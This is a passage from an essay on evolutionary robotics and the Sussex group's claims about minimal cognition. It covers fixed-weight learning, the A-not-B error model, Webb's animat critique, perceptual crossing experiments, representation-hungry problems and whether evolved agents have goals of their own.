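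His own robots learned with changeable connections. They normally approached lights but had to learn to avoid them when a brief, aversive sound played. As in real nerve cells, each connection changed according to which of its two cells fired first, and differences of milliseconds affected the change. Robots can therefore learn with either fixed or changeable connections, and nothing in the fixed-weight experiments suggests that brains don't use changes in their connections.

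The behavioural definition seems better for this purpose. The robot's performance improves because of its experience, the improvement carries over to later trials, and a different experience would have produced different behaviour.

A more serious limitation is that the robot had only two relations to choose between, so it needed to retain just one bit. Several two-state units could store more, since n of them have 2ⁿ combinations, but they would still store separate alternatives. To learn a quantity that can take any value in a range, a network needs something like a state that can settle at many neighbouring values or that drifts very slowly. Harvey studied this problem with Eduardo Izquierdo, and Beer joined them for a 2008 paper. Their papers include "Associative learning on a continuum in evolved dynamical networks" and "Hebbian Learning using Fixed Weight Evolved Dynamical 'Neural'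 Networks". Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between units that are active together, is the textbook example of learning by changing weights.

### Entrainment and the A-not-B error

The third example in the 2005 paper by Harvey and colleagues is the acquisition of entrainment during an agent's lifetime. The abstract does not describe the agents, the task or the results.

A standard equation for coupled rhythms helps distinguish acquired entrainment from inherited entrainment. Let φ be the amount by which an agent's rhythm lags behind an outside one. Then dφ/dt = Δω − K sin φ, where Δω is the difference between the two natural frequencies and K measures how strongly the outside rhythm affects the agent. The rhythms can lock together only if K is at least |Δω|. For rhythms of 1.1 and 1.0 beats per second, Δω is about 0.63 radians per second. An agent that starts with K = 0.8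 will lock on to the outside rhythm at its first exposure. One that starts with K = 0.3 cannot unless experience raises K or brings the agent's natural frequency closer to that of the outside rhythm.

Even an agent that inherits the ability takes a little time to lock onto a rhythm, and an observer could mistake this delay for learning. To show convincingly that an agent acquired the ability, an experimenter would have to expose the same agent to the rhythm early and late in life and show that it locks only later, or that it locks onto a wider range of rhythms later. Di Paolo had already studied entrainment in simulated agents that interacted through sound, but two agents can fall into a common rhythm without either acquiring a new ability.

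The Sussex group took up development more fully in a 2007 model of the A-not-B error, which Jean Piaget identified in infants. An experimenter hides a toy at place A several times, and each time the infant reaches there and finds it. The experimenter then hides the toy at place B while the infant watches, but the infant reaches for A again. Piaget argued that the infant does not yet understand that an object exists independently of the infant's actions. Esther Thelen, Linda Smith and others proposed instead that the error comes from how looking, reaching and remembering interact over time.

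Competition between two tendencies can produce such an error. Suppose that repeated reaching has left a tendency of strength 0.5 towards A, and that seeing the toy hidden at B creates a tendency of strength 1 towards B, which fades as e^(−t/T), where T is the time constant. The infant reaches correctly if allowed to move at once. If the delay is longer than about 0.69T, the older tendency is stronger and the infant reaches for A. The calculation includes no beliefs about objects, but an observer who saw only the result might think the infant had a mistaken belief about where the toy was.

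The 2007 agents had continuous-time networks with plastic connections. They could perform the A-not-B task, and when homeostasis controlled the plasticity, they made repeated errors in patterns similar to those of human infants. The errors became less frequent as the agents developed. Homeostatic plasticity could contribute to such errors because connections stop changing once repeated reaches to A keep the units within bounds. The old response can then weaken only after a new cue at B disturbs the units enough for the connections to start changing again.

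Infants and agents may make similar errors for different reasons, so the match does not show that infants have this kind of homeostatic plasticity. The researchers said they wanted to test whether evolved models could be used to explore development and suggest new hypotheses for experiments on natural populations. For that purpose, the model should predict how the errors change under a condition that wasn't used to build it, such as a new delay or a different number of reaches to A.

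### The necessity claims at stake

Di Paolo's inverted-vision robots show that an agent can recover from a disruption even if selection did not prepare its ancestors for it, and without an error signal about the task itself. The bounds on activity provide a kind of error signal, but only about the state of each unit. Because the robots' connections changed, their recovery doesn't show whether an agent with fixed connections could adapt to inverted vision.

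In 1994, Yamauchi and Beer had already produced a counterexample to the claim that learning requires changing connections. Tuci and colleagues refuted two further claims: that a fixed-weight controller needs hand-designed modules to combine learned and reactive behaviour, and that it needs the experimenter to supply a reinforcement signal. They did not show that learning is possible without any modules, since evolution may have produced some that nobody designed.

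The phrase "acquisition of entrainment" does not identify a necessary ingredient that the agents lacked, so it cannot support a refutation by itself. The A-not-B model counts against a more specific inference, that the pattern of an infant's errors shows an immature concept of objects. If a network can produce a similar pattern without the experimenters building in any such concept, the errors alone are not enough evidence for Piaget's explanation, though it could still be correct.

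## The main objections, the replies and the evidence

### Whether a model needs a real animal

Most evolved agents are not modelled on a particular species. Barbara Webb, who builds robots to test hypotheses about how crickets steer towards sound, objected to this practice in *Animals Versus Animats* (2009), and the journal *Adaptive Behavior* published a set of replies in the same issue. An animat is an artificial creature, simulated or physical, that need not copy a real species. Webb's subtitle, "Or Why Not Model the Real Iguana?", alludes to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's 1978 suggestion that researchers model a whole simple creature, even an imaginary one.

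Webb started from the premise that animats are models. Noble and de Pinedo, in *Iguana modelling is not the only game in town*, agreed with her that talk of "synthesis" had sometimes obscured this. Webb argued that if an animat is to be relevant to biology, its makers must eventually make some claim about the physical mechanisms of real animals and specify how the two systems correspond. She suspected that an invented animal was often "a convenient way to put off" empirical testing. Her cricket robot had led to several new hypotheses, and later investigations supported some and contradicted others.

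The need for correspondence is clearest when two systems behave alike. An evolved agent and a bee might find their way home by entirely different mechanisms, and a modeller who compares only their behaviour would not notice. *Some virtues of modeling with both hands*, a commentary that sides with Webb, likens ignoring evidence about biological mechanisms to giving up one's good hand. A modeller who ignores this evidence loses a way to check the finished model and a source of ideas for designing it.

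A model of an invented creature is not automatically more general than a model of a cricket. In *Can robots make good models of biological behaviour?* (2001), Webb argued that modellers cannot assume generality, though it might emerge from the study of specific cases.

Webb's criticism concerns the method in general. In *Never Mind the Iguana, What About the Tortoise?*, Phil Husbands, who had developed evolutionary robotics with Harvey, says that her main example was an agent evolved by Randall Beer, not any of the Sussex studies. He replies that she neglected models that serve as existence proofs. One example is the wheeled "tortoises" that the neurophysiologist Grey Walter built around 1950, with two artificial neurons each. They matched no particular animal, but their intricate behaviour counted against the prevailing view that complex behaviour needs many neurons.

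Bullock, in *In Defense of the Abstracted Animat*, pointed to the Hawk–Dove game, a standard model in evolutionary biology. Two animals contest a resource worth V. Hawks always fight, and doves give way to hawks. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning and the loser suffers harm worth C, so each expects (V − C)/2. Two doves expect V/2 each. If C is greater than V, a rare hawk does well among doves and a rare dove does well among hawks. The strategies do equally well when the share of hawks is V/C, which is 20 per cent if V is 2 and C is 10. The game is plainly relevant to biology, yet it describes no species. Bullock concluded that a model becomes relevant by engaging with existing biological ideas.

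The comparison is weaker for evolved robots. "Hawk" and "dove" are defined by what they do, so the mechanism behind them doesn't matter to the result. An evolved controller is a mechanism, and researchers usually want to learn from how it works.

Barandiaran and Chemero, in *Animats in the Modeling Ecosystem*, classed most animats as conceptual models, which explore the assumptions of a theory instead of targeting a natural system. Their example was a 1987 simulation of the Baldwin effect, in which learning during individual lives influences the evolution of inherited traits. The simulation revived interest in the effect, although it could not have targeted a single species. Seth (2009), in *Don't throw the baby iguana out with the bathwater*, welcomed Webb's critique but held that closely targeting a natural system was only one of many ways to achieve biological relevance.

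Harvey titled his own reply "Tool-makers versus tool-users: Division of Labour". Husbands described one such division in practice. Beer had offered his agent as a warm-up for a difficult kind of mathematical analysis, while other researchers were beginning to apply similar models to specific empirical studies.

Husbands also described an abstract model that led to a biological finding. In 2000 he and two colleagues simulated how nitric oxide, the gas that inspired the Sussex GasNets, spreads from nerve fibres. They invented the neural structures and took only a few parameters from data. Experimentalists then contacted them about meshes of very fine fibres in real brains, which were puzzling because a single fine fibre is a weak source of gas. A second model, in 2005, showed that many such fibres together could produce a strong signal, and in 2008 an experimental group reported evidence for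 this combined effect. The case counts against requiring a model to have a target species from the start. But the model became productive when researchers connected it with observations of real brains, and Husbands attributed its relevance to the few measured parameters.

The force of Webb's objection therefore depends on what a modeller claims. It is relevant to the broader 2005 proposal to study evolved agents as minimal models of cognition, but not to the existence proofs, because they make no claim about how any real animal works.

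### Perceptual crossing: evolved agents and human data

One of the empirical studies Husbands had in mind is Auvray, Lenay and Stewart's *Perceptual interactions in a minimalist virtual environment* (2009), an experiment on how people recognise each other through touch alone. Two blindfolded participants each move a cursor left and right along a line that wraps round on itself. A participant feels a touch on a finger whenever their cursor crosses the partner, a fixed object, or a "shadow" that copies the partner's movements from a set distance. Only the partner can feel the encounter and respond. The participants click when they think they have found the other person.

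Drawing on an earlier account of the experiment, Di Paolo, Rohde and Iizuka (2007) report in *Sensitivity to social contingency or stability of interaction?* that participants were right about 70 per cent of the time without training. Yet for a given number of contacts, participants were about as likely to click on the shadow as on the partner. They succeeded because they met the partner more often. When two people touch, both turn back to investigate and so keep meeting. A shadow moves away because the person it copies is still searching elsewhere.

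Suppose a participant cannot tell the partner from the shadow and clicks after one in ten contacts with anything that moves. If 70 of every 100 such contacts are with the partner, 70 per cent of the clicks will be correct.

Two-month-olds interact with their mothers over a live video link but become distressed when shown a recording of an earlier interaction. Some psychologists have attributed this difference to an innate module that detects whether another person is responding. Di Paolo and colleagues wanted to show that the interaction itself could produce such a difference, which would mean that the infants' behaviour alone is not enough evidence for a module.

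The experimenters evolved pairs of identical agents, each with a continuous-time recurrent neural network (CTRNN) and a single touch sensor, to find each other and stay close. At first, the agents evolved to stop at whatever they touched. This often worked, because one agent would run into the other while it waited, but it failed whenever an agent stopped at the fixed object or the shadow. The agents evolved to scan back and forth, as many people do, only after the experimenters added a small delay between contact and sensation.

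A delay makes an agent overshoot an object, so it has to turn back to find it again. At 200 pixels per second, the agent is 20 pixels past the object before it senses it if the delay is 0.1 seconds, and 60 pixels past if the delay is 0.3 seconds. Di Paolo and colleagues predicted that people with longer delays would likewise scan more widely.

This prediction is more informative than the agents' success at the task, because the human results were already known when the agents evolved. Researchers have since added delays of 300 and 600 milliseconds to the human task to study how delay affects the sense of another person's presence. To test the prediction, they would need to compare how widely participants move around a target at each delay, not just measure whether delay weakens or alters the sense of presence.

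The agents quickly evolved to tell the partner from the shadow but, unexpectedly, had more trouble with the fixed object, which people rarely mistook for a person. Two agents that scan each other keep meeting in roughly the same place, so each may sense something very like a fixed object. People, unlike the agents, can also sense where their hand is, and Di Paolo and colleagues suggested that they might notice that a fixed object always produces a touch at the same position. The worry that similar behaviour may come from different mechanisms is a practical one here, and the researchers could see the problem only because they had human data for comparison.

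Later work examined more than one successful solution. In *The Dynamics of Social Interaction Among Evolved Model Agents*, Merritt, Severino and Izquierdo (2023) identified 26 circuits that performed consistently well under rigorous tests. They replaced the agents' on/off sensor with a continuous one, which made it easier to analyse how the network's behaviour changes with its input. The agents maintained their interaction through activity that did not settle at a resting point. Merritt and colleagues also paired agents with partners with different controllers, since two identical agents might succeed because they match in a way that real partners would not.

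*Social contingency in embodied neural networks relies on co-constructed dynamical mechanisms* reports that every successful network in its simulations responded to a temporal pattern in its sensor that distinguished social from non-social contact, and that the interaction was stable only while that pattern was present. This gives the individual a larger role than Di Paolo and colleagues did in 2007, when they said that sensitivity to another's responses came from the interaction and not from either participant's perception. The two accounts are compatible if the pattern arises only when both agents respond, but an agent's own network still has to use it.

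### Problems that seem to need representations

Recognising a partner by touch is much easier than planning a journey. In "Doing without Representing?" (1994), the philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio argued that opponents of internal representation had chosen examples that were too easy. They called a problem "representation-hungry" if it requires an agent to deal with things that are absent, non-existent or merely possible, such as a bridge that might be closed tomorrow, or with things that share no simple physical feature. A coin, a painting and a share certificate may all be valuable, for example, but no sensor responds to value. In both kinds of case, an agent seems to need an inner state that stands for what its senses cannot supply.

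Clark and Toribio wrote about anti-representational research in general, 11 years before the Sussex paper. The dispute became more specific in 2003, when Beer published a detailed analysis of an evolved agent that moved sideways to catch falling circles and avoid falling diamonds. Beer explained its behaviour by treating the network, the body and the falling object as one dynamical system. Barandiaran and Chemero later counted this task as representation-hungry, but took the agent to show that the task did not require internal representations.

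That conclusion goes too far, because the object was in front of the agent while it chose, and its sensors could directly pick up differences between the two shapes. The agent is a counterexample to the claim that visual categorisation always requires a designer to build in representations, but it does not test Clark and Toribio's harder cases. Beer called the exercise "mental calisthenics" and did not offer it as a serious model of categorical perception.

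Shimon Edelman, a psychologist who studies vision, summed up his objection in the title of his commentary on Beer: "But Will It Scale Up? Not without Representations". To illustrate why scale matters, suppose objects vary in ten features, each with ten possible values. A system that needed a separate pattern of activity for each of the ten billion combinations could not acquire them all one at a time, but a system that represented the features separately and combined them would need only 100 basic elements. This calculation supports using reusable parts, but it does not show that they must be symbols of the kind a programmer would write.

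Di Paolo and Harvey also commented on Beer in that issue, in "Decisions and noise", an article on the scope of evolutionary methods and dynamical analysis. The experiments on fixed-weight learning partly answer Edelman. The robots responded to something absent, since their behaviour depended on where they had found the goal in earlier trials. But they had only two alternatives to remember, so they did not need to combine old elements in new ways.

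Chrisantha Fernando made that ability central to his argument in "Design for a Darwinian Brain" (2013). He argued that open-ended thought requires physical symbol systems, whose elements can be combined and recombined much as atoms form molecules. He did not reject evolution as a method, and proposed that symbol structures evolve inside the brain. In 2008 he and two colleagues had published a possible mechanism for copying neural networks in the brain. Researchers could answer him by evolving an agent that handles familiar elements in combinations that neither it nor its ancestors have met.

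Even a success of that kind would leave open how to explain it, because the evolved network might itself carry out symbolic operations. *Commentary on "The Modularity of Dynamic Systems"* argues that the real question is whether a dynamical description explains human cognition better than a computational one. A complete physical description of a computer can specify a machine that runs any LISP program, but it may not help someone understand what the program does. Harvey's view that representations depend on how an observer divides a network makes this question harder to avoid. If two descriptions fit the same network, researchers have to compare what each lets them predict and explain.

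### What recent robots change

In his 2005 chapter, Harvey called the computational approach "simply inappropriate for building autonomous robots". This now looks wrong as an engineering judgement, because developers build robots that use language models to interpret instructions and choose actions.

Harvey was mainly criticising robots whose designers gave them explicit internal models and rules for planning, whereas most of these systems' abilities come from training large neural networks. These systems make the Sussex group's 1992 forecast that nobody could keep designing controllers module by module more credible, but not its proposed remedy of artificial evolution, because their networks were trained by error correction instead.

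When the aim is to explain cognition, the new robots serve as existence proofs, just as evolved agents do. A robot controlled by a language model gives no reason to think that a crow uses language to pick up a nut, and it doesn't undermine the finding that a small network with fixed connections can learn.

### Whether evolved agents have goals of their own

"Autonomous" can also mean acting on goals of one's own, which a success rate does not measure. Xabier Barandiaran has criticised evolutionary robotics on this point, and so have Di Paolo and Hiroyuki Iizuka. They criticise the method in general, but Di Paolo co-wrote the 2005 paper, so the criticism comes partly from inside the group. The experimenter writes a fitness function that rewards a robot for approaching the light, but the robot itself loses nothing by staying in the dark.

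In "Defining Agency" (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde proposed three conditions for an agent's goals to be its own. The agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings, actively regulate its exchanges with them, and do so according to norms that arise from its own continued existence. A bacterium that swims towards sugar meets these conditions. It uses the sugar to maintain the chemical processes that keep it together and allow it to swim, and those processes stop if it goes too long without finding any. Sugar is therefore good for the bacterium whether or not an observer judges it to be.

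In "How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour" (2008), Di Paolo and Iizuka criticised models that treat autonomy as one more function to evolve. They showed the weakness of this approach by building an agent that could issue instructions to itself. Their alternative was an agent with homeostatic plasticity that developed preferences. Its past behaviour affected its internal stability, which affected what it did next, so neither the current stimulus nor a fixed internal command determined its preference.

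Barandiaran and Matthew Egbert later modelled habits as patterns of behaviour that maintain themselves through repetition. For example, suppose a habit loses 20 per cent of its strength each day, gains 0.3 each day the agent performs it, and occurs only while its strength is at least 1. With daily practice the strength approaches 1.5. If something then prevents the behaviour for two days, the strength falls to 0.96 and the habit does not return. The habit must be performed to persist, somewhat as the bacterium must feed to survive.

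These proposals move the source of the goal closer to the agent, but the experimenter still sets the conditions. Someone chose the 20 per cent loss and the threshold of 1 in this calculation, just as Di Paolo chose the bounds on his robots' activity. A simulated habit disappears because an equation makes it disappear. Supporters can reply that evolution and chemistry also set the conditions under which a bacterium survives, and that the system's current organisation matters, not where it came from. But by that standard, using a fitness function cannot by itself disqualify an evolved robot. The better objection is that most evolved robots do nothing to keep themselves in existence.

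How much this objection weakens the 2005 argument depends on the behaviour. A robot can learn where a goal is even if the experimenter chose the goal, so the objection does not affect the fixed-weight experiments. It is much more serious for desire and fear, which Harvey included among the behaviours that artificial creatures might display. An animal fears a predator because the predator could kill it. If fear requires having something to lose, a robot that merely flees is not yet the counterexample.
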